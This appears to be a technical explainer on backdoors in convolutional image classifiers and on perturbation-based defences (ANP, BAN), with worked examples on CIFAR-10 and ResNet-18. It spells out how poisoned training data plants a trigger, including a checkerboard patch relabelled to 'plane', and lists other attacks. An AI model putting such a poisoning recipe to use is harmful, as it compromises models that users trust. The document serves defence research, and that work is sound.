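# Sensitivity to weight and neuron perturbation as a marker of backdoor channels in convolutional networks

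## Backdoors, channels and the two kinds of sensitivity

A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but outputs a class the attacker chose whenever a picture contains the trigger, a particular pattern or transformation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built some of the earliest examples in *BadNets*. One was a road-sign detector that mistook about 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when a yellow square the size of a Post-it note was placed at the bottom of the sign.

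The attacker is whoever trained the model, either a cloud service the user hired or a stranger who uploaded the network to a public repository. Testing the model's accuracy on the user's own private images doesn't reveal the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained backdoored networks to mistake one chosen handwritten digit for another. On clean images, the error rate of these networks was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and sometimes lower.

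The holder of a suspect model therefore has to look inside it. Two methods for convolutional networks assume that a backdoor runs through a few unusually sensitive channels, the units that make up each layer. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, change the channels' weights and observe how the predictions change (adversarial neuron perturbation). Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, use only the weights to compute an upper limit on how strongly each channel can respond to a change in the image (the channel Lipschitz bound). Both groups call the channels they look for "sensitive", but they mean different things by the word.

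### How a poisoned training set plants a backdoor

The running case is Wu and Wang's version of the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. The attacker takes 5% of the training images in every class except "plane", pastes a 3×3 black-and-white checkerboard into the bottom right corner of each, and changes its label to "plane". "Plane" is the target label. On the full training set this comes to 250 images from each of nine classes, so the plane class grows to 7,250 images and every other class shrinks to 4,750. (Wu and Wang held back a tenth of the training data for the defender, so the real counts were about a tenth lower.)

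Nothing else about the training needs to change. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels, averaged over all the training images. A frog with a checkerboard and the label "plane" adds to the loss while the network classifies it as a frog. The network can reduce the loss on both these frogs and the 4,750 untouched ones by learning a checkerboard detector that overrides everything else in the picture. If it simply stopped recognizing frogs, the errors on the untouched frogs would add far more to the loss than the altered ones do. The detector is easy to learn because the patch, though it covers only nine of 1,024 pixels, always looks the same and sits in the same place.

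Gu and colleagues explain the result by imagining two networks, one that classifies the image and one that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot deliver this combined network because the user has specified the architecture. Ordinary training on poisoned images instead fits the trigger network into the existing weights.

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class. Images of planes, the target class, are excluded because a model without a backdoor would score about 10% just by classifying them correctly. After 200 passes over the data, Wu and Wang's model had a clean accuracy of 93.73% and an attack success rate of 99.97%.

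### Other triggers, other labels

As *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) points out, people and algorithms easily detect a fixed patch used as a trigger, and later attackers made the trigger harder to see, left the labels correct, or gave each image its own trigger. The table describes the attacks used to test the two methods; the percentages are Wu and Wang's settings.

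| Attack | Trigger | How the attacker plants it |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A fixed patch in a fixed place | Pastes it on images of other classes and relabels them |
| Blended | Random noise over the whole image, mixed in at 20% strength | Relabels, as in BadNets |
| Trojan | A pattern optimized to excite chosen neurons of a trained network | Retrains that network, without needing the original training data |
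| SIG | A sinusoidal stripe pattern over the whole image | Adds it to 80% of the target class and leaves the labels alone |
| Clean-label | 3×3 checkerboards in all four corners | Adds them to 80% of the target class, with distortions that make the pictured object hard to recognize, and leaves the labels alone |
| Input-aware | A different pattern for each image, from a generator network | Trains the generator and the classifier together |
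| WaNet | A slight warping of the image, hard for people to see | Trains on warped images with changed labels |
| SSBA | An invisible pattern specific to each image | Trains on such images with changed labels |

The attacker also chooses which classes the triggered images are assigned to. An all-to-one attack sends them all to a single class, as in the running case. An all-to-all attack sends the images of each class to a different wrong class, usually the next one in the list, so that class 3 becomes class 4 and the last class becomes class 0. All-to-all attacks have lower success rates. Wu and Wang's input-aware attack reached 98.49% all-to-one and 92.88% all-to-all. This gap is expected, because the model must still recognize a triggered frog to move it to the class after "frog". An all-to-all attack can therefore hardly succeed more often than the model classifies correctly, and this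 model's clean accuracy was 94.10%. For the same reason, an all-to-all backdoor depends on the ordinary channels in a way that an all-to-one backdoor does not.

### Channels, and where the figure of 4,810 comes from

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter is a block of weights. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a feature map. A channel is a feature map together with the weights that produce it. Wu and Wang, like much of the literature, call it a neuron. In a layer with 512 input channels and 3×3 filters, each output channel has 4,608 weights.

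Before the next layer uses the map, it passes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones as they are. For channel k this gives

h_k = ReLU(w_k · h + b_k),

where h holds the outputs of the previous layer, w_k the channel's weights and b_k its bias. A channel whose sum is negative for nearly all untriggered images has an output near zero on them and counts as dormant.

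Most modern networks insert one more step, batch normalization, between the convolution and the ReLU. During training this step takes each channel's raw output z, subtracts the mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned number, the scale γ, and adds another, the shift β. Along the way it keeps running averages of the mean and the variance, the running statistics, and the finished network uses these in place of the batch's own values:

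output = γ · (z − μ) / s + β,

with μ the running mean and s the running standard deviation. In the finished network all four are constants. The step then only rescales the channel's weights by γ/s and moves its bias, which is why Zheng and colleagues treat a convolution and its batch normalization as a single linear layer.

Pruning a channel means removing it, in practice by setting its weights to zero. Wu and Wang keep the bias to protect clean accuracy, so a channel pruned by their method outputs the same constant for every image.

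Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, the smallest of the residual networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, compared on the ImageNet photographs. Its convolutions come in pairs, and a shortcut around each pair adds the pair's input to its output. Where the number of channels doubles, input and output no longer match in size, and an extra 1×1 convolution on the shortcut corrects this. Wu and Wang state that ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons, against 11 million individual weights, without giving the sum. It follows from He and colleagues' layer list:

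| Part of the network | Main convolutions | Shortcut convolutions | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 × 64 | none | 64 |
| Stage 1 | 4 × 64 | none | 256 |
| Stage 2 | 4 × 128 | 1 × 128 | 640 |
| Stage 3 | 4 × 256 | 1 × 256 | 1,280 |
| Stage 4 | 4 × 512 | 1 × 512 | 2,560 |
| All convolutions | 17 | 3 | 4,800 |

The ten output units, one per CIFAR-10 class, bring the total to 4,810, so one per cent of ResNet-18 is about 48 channels. More than half of all its channels are in the last stage. The total includes the filters in the shortcuts. Kaiming He and colleagues also describe a variant that pads the shortcuts with zeros instead of using filters, and it would have only 3,914 neurons.

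### What the defender has to work with

The defender has downloaded a trained model and can read and change every weight. She does not have the training data and does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether the model has a backdoor. Wu and Wang usually assume she has 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, though some of their experiments use only 50. The public code for *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), a later pruning method, also draws 500 by default. Zheng and colleagues assume she has no clean images.

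A defender with 500 images can estimate clean accuracy to within about a percentage point, provided she has not already used them to repair the model. She cannot measure the attack success rate, because that requires the trigger. Every attack success rate in this literature comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

### Sensitivity to the weights and sensitivity to the input

The idea that a backdoor occupies a few channels goes back to Gu and colleagues' observations of their own networks. In the digit classifiers, some first-layer filters seemed to detect only the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign network, where signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, but its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defense on this in *Fine-Pruning*.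 They pruned the channels that stay dormant on clean images, and this weakened or removed the backdoor in the three networks they tried.

Gu and colleagues also ran what looks in hindsight like a first test of sensitivity. They multiplied the input weights of those three groups by a constant, then retrained the network's final layers on Swedish road signs, as an unsuspecting user might. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered signs and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs. So changing the weights of a few channels affected the model even without a trigger, although the retraining makes the clean figure hard to interpret.

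This experiment varied the weights. A channel is weight-sensitive if a modest change to its own weights and bias greatly changes the model's predictions. This depends on the path from the channel to the final answer, and measuring it requires running images through the model. A channel is input-sensitive if a small change to the image greatly changes the channel's own output. This depends on the path from the image to the channel, and the weights along that path are enough to compute an upper bound on it. The two need not go together, since a channel can be highly input-sensitive and still have no influence on the prediction if later layers don't use its output.

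Zheng and colleagues argue that input sensitivity lies closer to the nature of a backdoor, because a trigger is by definition a small change to the image with a large effect. There is good reason to expect a channel that detects the trigger to score high on both input and weight sensitivity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the weighted sum w · x lies between 0 and 1 on all clean images, the checkerboard adds 5 to it, and the bias is −1.2. On clean images the total never exceeds −0.2, so the channel is dormant; with the patch in place it outputs about 4. The channel is input-sensitive because changing nine pixels shifts the sum by 5, while clean images differ by at most 1. It is also weight-sensitive. If the weights increase by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the total on clean images can reach 0.68. The channel then fires on some images that contain no trigger, and if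 later layers turn its activity into "plane", the network classifies those images as planes.

But the argument depends on the numbers chosen. If the same channel has a bias of −3, it still detects the checkerboard, with an output between 2 and 3, and is exactly as input-sensitive as before because its weights are the same. After the same 40% changes, however, the total on clean images peaks at −0.4, so the channel stays inactive. A test that perturbs the weights would therefore miss a detector with a wide enough margin.

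Input sensitivity can mislead too. A channel that helps tell cats from dogs also has to respond strongly to small differences, so it may score as high as a trigger detector. The detector may also be spread across several channels, so that none of them necessarily stands out. Gu and colleagues suspected that their road-sign network assembled its detector over several layers. An attacker who knows what the defender looks for can also design an attack to counter that defence. Liu and colleagues, for example, built one that puts clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons.

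The claim that backdoor channels are the sensitive ones is therefore a hypothesis, and high scores in a backdoored model are not enough to confirm it. The test also needs a model trained the same way but without poisoned data, to show how many channels score just as high when there is no backdoor.

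## Testing a model by perturbing its weights

Wu and Wang compared models by searching for the change to each model's channels, within a set limit, that did the most damage. They then counted the mistakes the changed model made on clean images. The test doesn't require the trigger or a guess at the target label.

### The perturbation and the search for it

Each channel gets two numbers, δ_k for its weights and ξ_k for its bias, and its output becomes

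h_k = ReLU((1 + δ_k) w_k · h + (1 + ξ_k) b_k).

With δ_k = 0.4, every weight in the channel's filter grows by 40%. Because all the weights change by the same factor, the filter still responds to the same pattern, but more strongly relative to the bias. ResNet-18 has 4,810 channels, so the whole perturbation has 9,620 numbers, two for each channel.

The budget ε confines each of these numbers to the interval from −ε to ε. Within those limits Wu and Wang maximize the loss on clean images:

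max L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]^n.

Here L is the average classification loss, n is the number of channels, and ⊙ multiplies each channel's parameters by that channel's factor. The same parameter changes apply to all the images, whereas an ordinary adversarial example alters one image and leaves the model unchanged.

The search uses projected gradient descent from a random starting point. Each step computes how the loss depends on every δ and ξ, moves them in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any value that has left the interval back into it. Wu and Wang ran 300 steps of size 0.001. In the usual version of the algorithm, each value moves by at most the step size, so it can travel at most 0.3 over the whole run, which isn't enough to cross from −0.4 to 0.4. The search may therefore miss the worst perturbation, so the error rates it finds are lower bounds on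 the worst-case error rate.

### Why batch normalization gets in the way

If a channel's weights and bias both grow by 40%, its raw output grows by 40% on every image, and so do the output's mean and standard deviation over the batch. Batch normalization subtracts that mean and divides by that standard deviation, so the normalized output doesn't change.

Unequal changes to the weights and bias also cancel. Subtracting the mean removes the bias whatever its size, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor on the weights. These changes would therefore have no effect on the quantity being maximized.

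This holds only while the normalization step recomputes its mean and standard deviation from the perturbed outputs. In a finished network with fixed running statistics, a 40% increase would pass through as γ(1.4z − μ)/s + β. Wu and Wang avoid the problem in both cases by perturbing the scale and the shift, which act after the normalization:

output = (1 + δ) γ (z − μ)/s + (1 + ξ) β.

The scaled term takes the place of w · h in the original formula, and the shift β takes the place of the bias.

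### Three models and two controls

Wu and Wang ran the search on three ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. One had no backdoor, one had the BadNets backdoor from the running case, and one had an input-aware backdoor. Both attacks used "plane" as the target label. In their plots, the error rate on clean images rose with the budget in all three models and was higher in the backdoored models at any given budget.

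When the backdoored models misclassified an image, they usually labelled it "plane", the target class, although none of the images contained a trigger. The benign model's errors went to other classes, such as class 3, "cat". If a benign model can also drift towards a particular class under perturbation, a defender who doesn't know the target label can't identify a backdoor from a concentration of errors on one class alone. The backdoored models failed more often than the benign model and assigned a much larger share of images to the target class.

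Wu and Wang tested whether class imbalance could explain why the BadNets model labels so many images "plane" when its weights are perturbed. The BadNets training set has 7,250 images labelled "plane" and 4,750 in each other class, so a model trained on it might default to "plane" when disturbed. They trained a control model on a set with the same imbalance but no poison, replacing the mislabelled images with extra genuine planes from another labelled collection. Under perturbation, the control model had almost the same error rate as the original benign model and labelled far fewer images "plane" than the BadNets model did.

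They also tested a backdoor without a class imbalance. The SIG attack changes no labels, so every class keeps its 5,000 images. The SIG model still had a higher error rate than the benign models, and most of its errors fell on the target label. The effect therefore requires neither a class imbalance nor mislabelled training images.

The controls are well chosen, but the comparison covers only five kinds of model on one dataset and one architecture. The curves also do not show which channels are responsible, because the search changes all of them together.

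### Waking a dormant channel

Wu and Wang explain the result by dormancy. A backdoor channel is nearly silent on clean images, and a suitable perturbation raises its output until the later layers respond as if the trigger were present. In the earlier example of a trigger detector, with w · h = 1.0 and b = −1.2, setting δ = +0.4 and ξ = −0.4 raised the sum from −0.2 to 0.68. A much smaller budget is enough, since the channel wakes as soon as

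(1 + ε) · 1.0 > (1 − ε) · 1.2, that is, ε > 0.2/2.2 ≈ 0.09.

In general, a channel with a positive weighted sum a and a negative bias −c, where c is larger than a, fires only if the budget exceeds (c − a)/(c + a). For the detector with a bias of −3, which a 40% change could not activate, this threshold is 50%. The threshold also depends on the image. With the bias back at −1.2, it is about 0.41 for an image where w · h is only 0.5, so at ε = 0.4 the channel fires on some clean images but not others. On clean images its output is at most 0.68, compared with about 4 when the checkerboard is present. The later layers must amplify this output, which they can do because the search rescales their channels too.

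So far the example supports the explanation, but it depends on the two terms having opposite signs. In their text, Wu and Wang instead consider a channel where w · h and b are both positive, and propose enlarging both. Such a channel already has a positive output, so it counts as dormant only if both terms are tiny. A 40% increase then turns 0.01 into 0.014, which will hardly change a prediction. They add in a footnote that reducing the magnitude of a negative term also increases the output. This does increase the sum, but the ReLU outputs zero until the sum is positive.

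| Weighted sum | Bias | Channel on the clean image | Effect of its own rescaling when ε is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Already active, perhaps weakly | Multiplies the output by at most 1 + ε |
| Positive | Negative, larger in size | Silent | Wakes it if ε is large enough |
| Negative, larger in size | Positive | Silent | Wakes it if ε is large enough |
| Negative | Negative | Silent | Cannot wake it |

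When both terms are negative, shrinking each by the factor 1 − ε gives the largest possible sum, which is still negative.

Batch normalization can produce this case in a channel that responds only to the trigger. For example, a channel's raw output might be 0 on clean images and 1 on the 4.5% of training images that carry the checkerboard. Its running mean is then 0.045 and its running standard deviation about 0.21, so normalization turns the clean value into about −0.22 and the triggered value into about 4.6. If the scale is positive and the shift is negative, the scaled value and the shift are both negative on every clean image, so rescaling the channel may not activate it on those images.

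Changes in earlier layers can still turn a channel's negative total positive. Suppose a channel receives 2.0 through its positive weights and 2.5 through its negative ones, from different channels of the previous layer, and has a bias of −0.3. The total is −0.8, and rescaling the channel itself can raise that only to −0.48. If the previous layer's channels that feed the positive weights increase by 40% and those that feed the negative weights decrease by 40%, the inputs become 2.8 and 1.5, and the total rises to 1.0. Wu and Wang perturb all layers together, so their search can find such combinations. The only exceptions are first-layer channels, because their inputs are pixels.

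Dormancy remains a plausible explanation of the experiment, but it is often a property of a whole path through the network. The perturbation that activates a detector may be mostly in ordinary channels upstream of it. A model's sensitivity is therefore weaker evidence that its sensitive channels are the backdoor channels.

The perturbation must be adversarial because the upstream changes also have to be coordinated. If 400 channels each contribute 0.1 to a sum, changing every contribution by 40% in the same direction shifts the sum by 16. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is 0.8. Consistent with this, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) note in *APEX* that simple, unoptimized noise on the image or the weights typically doesn't drive a backdoored model to its target class.

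They found that random noise does distinguish backdoored models from benign ones when it is added directly to the hidden activations. They added Gaussian noise after every activation function, left the weights and the image unchanged, and recorded the predicted class over many runs. With enough noise, the image no longer influenced the prediction. Benign models then spread their predictions over many classes, while backdoored models predicted the target class in the great majority of runs, across five attacks and three architectures. The effect was weaker in shallower convolutional networks.

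This independently supports the idea that a backdoored network has a route to the target label that needs no trigger. Injecting noise also avoids the problem of the signs, because the noise grows without limit while the biases stay fixed. A strongly negative bias, which protects a detector against rescaling, therefore eventually makes no difference.

### Is a 40% change small?

Wu and Wang describe the perturbation as multiplication by a relatively small number. They chose a budget of 0.4 for pruning, while the error curves cover a range of budgets. Changes of 40% to individual channels compound from layer to layer. In a plain chain of 17 layers, raising every channel's weights and bias by 40% multiplies the signal by 1.4 seventeen times, a factor of about 300. The factor is different for ResNet-18, which has shortcuts, but the example shows that a network under this budget can behave quite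 unlike the original.

Other models tolerate only smaller perturbations. When Wu and Wang applied their pruning method to MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, ε = 0.4 prevented it from converging, so they halved the budget. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a detector built on the same perturbation, used 0.3 for CIFAR-10, 0.2 for Tiny-ImageNet and 0.1 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, because larger noise would destroy the model.

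In another respect the perturbation is quite restricted, since it can only stretch or shrink a filter. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a given change in the output:

ΔW = ΔZ · A⁺,

where A holds the layer's inputs for the images in question, A⁺ is its pseudoinverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none), and ΔZ is the change required in the layer's own raw output. The formula carries over to convolutional layers, because one can write a convolution as a matrix multiplication over image patches. If the goal is a particular final prediction, one first has to work back through the later layers to find ΔZ. ReLU and pooling cannot be fully inverted, so there the result may be only an upper limit on the smallest change. For a single channel before its ReLU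 this difficulty doesn't arise.

With one patch h and one channel, the formula gives a smallest weight change of length Δz/‖h‖, the required increase divided by the length of the input. If the filter in the running example has length 2 and the input has length 5, then w · h = 1.0 means they are far from parallel. Raising the sum by 0.2, enough to bring the channel to its threshold, takes a weight change of length 0.2/5 = 0.04, or 2% of the filter's length. Stretching the filter to get the same result would require a 20% increase in its length. An unrestricted attack on the weights could therefore use a change ten times smaller here, but it could also make the filter respond to a new pattern, and the resulting errors would reveal less about what the network had already learned.

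A 40% perturbation is large, but it allows only a narrow kind of change. How a matching model that was never poisoned behaves under the same budget matters more than whether 40% counts as small. If the budget is too small, trigger detectors with a wide margin stay inactive, and if it is too large, the unpoisoned model also fails and the comparison can no longer tell the two models apart.

### From perturbation to a detector

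A defender usually has to judge a single model without a twin to compare it with. Xu and colleagues began with the same maximization, running 30 gradient steps on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which had been held out from training. The noise alone was unreliable because its effect varied a good deal between searches, which they attribute to the random starting point. They therefore added another step to the method.

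This step works on the features that enter the final classification layer, 8,192 numbers per image in the CIFAR-10 case they report. It learns a feature mask m, with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature, by minimizing

L(g ⊙ m) − L(g ⊙ (1 − m)) + λ|m|.

Here g stands for the features, L for the loss when the final layer sees only the masked version, and |m| for the sum of the mask's values. The part that m keeps should classify clean images correctly, the remainder should classify them wrongly, and the penalty λ|m| keeps the mask from growing without need. (The masks in Wu and Wang's pruning method are something else, since they multiply a channel's weights.)

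BAN then runs clean images through the perturbed network, passes only the remainder 1 − m to the final layer, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one class. For all-to-all attacks, it examines each original class separately. In a four-layer fully connected network with a BadNets backdoor, 3,607 of 5,000 clean images were classified as the target label, compared with 419 in the benign counterpart.

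The main test used 20 models per condition on CIFAR-10, with three architectures and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, input-aware, and BppAttack, whose trigger is a slight coarsening and dithering of the colours. The table sums the results over the attacks. Neural Cleanse, an older detector, searches for a small patch for each class that makes the model assign every image to that class. BTI-DBF, a recent detector, separates benign from backdoor features. The table shows results for a version that Xu and colleagues repaired.

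| Architecture | Neural Cleanse | Repaired BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, backdoored models flagged (of 100) | 51 | 96 | 98 |
| VGG16, backdoored models flagged (of 100) | 56 | 84 | 94 |
| DenseNet121, backdoored models flagged (of 100) | 51 | 80 | 98 |
| All three, clean models flagged (of 60) | 0 | 9 | 0 |

BAN correctly classified 350 of the 360 models (97.2%), compared with 86.4% for the repaired BTI-DBF. It also correctly classified all 60 models on Tiny-ImageNet and the ImageNet subset, and detected 18 of 20 models with a clean-label backdoor. BAN scales well because it doesn't repeat its search for every class. On the ImageNet subset, it took about 19 minutes per model, compared with 97 for BTI-DBF.

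Xu and colleagues also report that earlier detectors miss some types of backdoor. Neural Cleanse found all 20 ResNet-18 models with a BadNets backdoor but none of the 20 with an input-aware backdoor, which has no single trigger patch. Newer detectors, which look for the trigger's effect on the network's features, did worse on BadNets, the simplest attack. FeatureRE caught 14 of the 20 BadNets models, Unicorn 18, and BTI-DBF in its original form only 5. According to Xu and colleagues, these methods rely on backdoor features being clearly distinct from benign ones, which is not the case for BadNets.

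Another fault in BTI-DBF was that its formula lacked the penalty on the mask, so the mask could keep everything. For a BadNets model, the mask's values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, which left almost nothing in the remainder, where the backdoor should have appeared. Adding the penalty raised the number of BadNets models detected from 5 to 18.

That repair makes it harder to attribute BAN's advantage to the neuron noise. The repaired BTI-DBF uses no noise, yet it comes within two models of BAN on ResNet-18, the architecture in Wu and Wang's experiment. BAN's advantage appears on VGG16 and DenseNet121, but noise is not the only difference between the methods, since BTI-DBF also trains a generator to reconstruct the trigger.

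The choice of λ calls for some caution because the mask is sensitive to it. In the example Xu and colleagues give, the mask's values add up to 7,898 at λ = 0.7 and to 597 at 0.8, and they use 0.75. They chose this value without knowing whether a model had a backdoor, but a defender with another architecture would have to choose λ again. They also had to change the settings of two rival detectors, because FeatureRE failed on BadNets with its defaults and Unicorn flagged every model, including the benign ones. Their own method raised no false alarms on 60 clean models, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

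BAN classifies the model as a whole, so a defender who wants to remove the backdoor by pruning still has to identify which of the 4,810 channels carry it.

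## Learning which channels to prune from perturbation

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses the same perturbation to rank channels. Wu and Wang give every channel a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They adjust all the masks together until the network classifies clean images correctly even under an adversarial perturbation. If perturbing a channel can cause errors, lowering its mask reduces the damage. They then prune the channels with masks below a cut-off.

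### The objective

In the notation of the previous section, ANP looks for the masks m that solve

min over m ∈ [0, 1]^n of α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]^n of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b).

The first term is the masked network's loss on clean images, and the second is its loss on the same images after the worst perturbation within the budget. The coefficient α balances the two, with values near 1 favouring clean accuracy and values near 0 favouring resistance to the perturbation. The defender must eventually keep or prune each channel, but 4,810 such choices have too many combinations to search. Wu and Wang therefore let the masks take any value between 0 and 1 and round them afterwards.

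The perturbation is added to the mask m, so the channel's weights can be scaled by any factor from m − ε to m + ε. With ε = 0.4, even a channel whose mask is 0 can have weights at 40% of their original values.

The trigger detector from the earlier example shows how this lowers a mask. Its weighted sum is at most 1.0 on clean images and its bias is −1.2. Without a perturbation it is silent whatever its mask, so the first term gives no reason to keep it or to remove it. Under the worst perturbation of the channel itself, its total on the most favourable clean image is

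(m + 0.4) · 1.0 − 0.6 · 1.2 = m − 0.32.

At m = 1 this is the 0.68 found earlier. If the detector's activity causes errors, lowering the mask reduces them until m reaches 0.32, where the channel stops activating and lowering the mask further has no effect. The mask would then remain above Wu and Wang's cut-off of 0.2. But if the upstream channels also raise the detector's input by 40%, the total stays positive until m is about 0.11. The detector's final mask, like whether it activates, therefore depends on the whole path leading to it.

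By contrast, the mask of a channel that helps tell cats from dogs tends to stay near 1, because lowering it usually raises the clean loss and often the perturbed loss too.

### One round of the algorithm

Every mask starts at 1. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of 128 clean images.
2. Draw a random δ and ξ for every channel, uniformly between −ε and ε.
3. Compute whether raising each δ and ξ would raise or lower the loss, and move each one by ε in the direction that raises it.
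4. Clip any value outside the budget back to the limit.
5. Compute the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the masks, move the masks one step against it, and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.

By default, Wu and Wang run 2,000 rounds on 500 images, with random crops and horizontal flips, a learning rate of 0.2 and momentum of 0.9. They set ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2. The high learning rate lets a mask move most of the way from 1 to 0 in a limited number of rounds, but it makes the adjustments coarser.

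The single signed step in the third line replaces the 300-step search that compared whole models, and it needs less computation. A value that starts on the favourable side of zero ends at the limit, and any other ends between zero and the limit. On average, the perturbation reaches three quarters of the limit.

The random start matters because, if the detector is inactive at the starting point, small changes to its δ and ξ have no effect on the loss. The gradient is then zero, so the signed step leaves both values unchanged and that round provides no information for learning the mask. For the detector above, with nothing changed upstream, a random start activates the channel in about 30% of draws at ε = 0.4 but only 0.4% at ε = 0.1. The best perturbation at ε = 0.1 would still be just large enough to activate it.

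The printed algorithm almost certainly contains a misprint. The line that should clip ξ instead clips δ a second time and assigns the result to ξ. Following it literally would change each channel's weights and bias by the same factor. With the masks at 1, this multiplies the channel's total by a positive number, so a negative total stays negative and a dormant channel could not become active through its own rescaling.

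In networks with batch normalization, the mask acts on the scale γ, where the perturbation also acts:

output = (m + δ) γ (z − μ)/s + (1 + ξ) β.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) reran ANP as part of an audit of how much backdoor defenses reduce accuracy. They report that three details of the reference implementation each mattered: the mask multiplies only the scale, α weights the clean loss, and the noise is new in every round. Mistakenly applying α = 0.2 to the perturbed loss would in effect run ANP at α = 0.8, which is outside the range that works.

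Pruning can raise a channel's output because the mask does not change the shift β. Suppose a channel's scaled value is −0.5 on clean images and its shift is 0.2. Before pruning, the ReLU turns the total of −0.3 into zero, and after pruning the channel outputs 0.2 on every image. This constant carries no information about the trigger, and the defender can fold its effect into the next layer's biases and delete the channel to make the network smaller.

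### Why Wu and Wang learn masks and not weights

Over 2,000 rounds the optimizer passes through the 500 images about 500 times. If it could change all 11 million weights, it could easily fit those images at the expense of others, but ANP lets it change only one mask per channel. Wu and Wang found that fine-tuning all the weights on the same 500 images, at the learning rate that best removed the backdoors, lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points on average, compared with 1.5 for ANP.

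The number of unknowns can't be the whole explanation, because the 4,810 masks still outnumber the 500 labelled images by almost ten to one. The masks are also limited in what they can do. A mask can weaken a filter but can't make it detect a new pattern, and the final rounding removes any fine adjustment that happened to suit the 500 images. More data still helps. ANP lost less than one point of accuracy on each of the six attacks with 5,000 images, and 4 to 9 points with 50.

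Pruning also makes the outcome easier to interpret than fine-tuning does. ANP leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from removing channels. *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor* describes a related method that fine-tunes the network after pruning, so its results combine the effects of both steps.

Each mask update requires one extra pass for the perturbation. ANP took about four minutes per model in Wu and Wang's tests, compared with a minute and a half for fine-tuning and 24 minutes for Fine-Pruning.

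### What happens without the perturbation

Setting α = 1 removes the perturbed term, so the optimization only searches for masks that keep clean accuracy high. Wu and Wang ran both versions on a BadNets model. With the perturbation, a distinct group of masks fell to zero and the attack success rate dropped during the optimization. Without it, no mask came close to zero and the attack success rate stayed high throughout. This is expected from the detector example, because the clean loss hardly depends on the mask of a channel that is inactive on clean images.

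Wu and Wang then pruned the channels in order of their masks, smallest first, using masks learned with perturbation (ANP) and without it. Both rankings defeated the backdoor once more than 5% of the channels were gone. Wu and Wang point out that backdoor channels need only slightly smaller masks than the rest to be pruned first. The success of the masks learned without perturbation suggests that the backdoor channels weren't completely inactive on clean images, because an inactive channel's mask would have stayed at 1. The rankings differed in which other channels they removed, and beyond 5%, clean accuracy fell sharply for the masks learned without perturbation but stayed fairly high for ANP's.

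So for this model, the perturbation mainly kept useful channels from being pruned. This helps a defender, but it is weaker evidence that sensitivity to perturbation marks backdoor channels than the mask values alone would suggest. Pruning channels in random order for comparison would show how much each ranking contributed to the fall in attack success.

The masks separate early. After 20 rounds, removing the 4% of channels with the smallest masks cut the attack success rate to 6.28%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 86.65%. As long as less than 8% of the channels were pruned, 100 rounds worked about as well as 2,000.

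Longer training made the ranking slightly worse in that, after 2,000 rounds, Wu and Wang had to prune about one percentage point more of the network before the attack failed. They suspect that the later rounds give small mask values to sensitive channels unrelated to the backdoor. Some such channels are to be expected, because benign models also react to the perturbation, though less strongly.

### Choosing the budget and the trade-off

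A larger budget and a longer search both strengthen the perturbation. Wu and Wang varied both on a model with the Blended backdoor, and the table gives the attack success rate after pruning.

| Gradient steps per round | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.19% | 0.46% |
| 2 | 13.40% | 1.30% |
| 5 | 1.06% | 5.30% |
| 10 | 0.90% | 31.34% |

Extra steps help with the small budget, where one step is too weak, but do harm with the large one. Wu and Wang explain that so many channels then become sensitive that the method can no longer identify the backdoor channels. The defender can't detect this failure from clean accuracy, which at ε = 0.4 was slightly higher after ten steps (94.28%) than after one (93.44%).

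This fits poorly with the theory behind the method, because more steps should bring the search closer to the true maximum in the objective, yet at ε = 0.4 they leave more of the backdoor in place. ANP's success at its default settings therefore depends partly on solving the inner maximization poorly. The objective describes the method's general aim, but the ranking depends on the combination of budget and search used.

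For a BadNets model with one step per round, a wide range of α works. Wu and Wang got an attack success rate below 4% for any α up to 0.6 and a clean accuracy of at least 90% for any α of at least 0.1. They give 0.2 to 0.7 as the stable range for ε. Some of the backdoor remains at ε = 0.2, where the attack success rate is 7.45%. Above 0.7, the optimization converges poorly, so the masks no longer protect the useful channels and clean accuracy falls.

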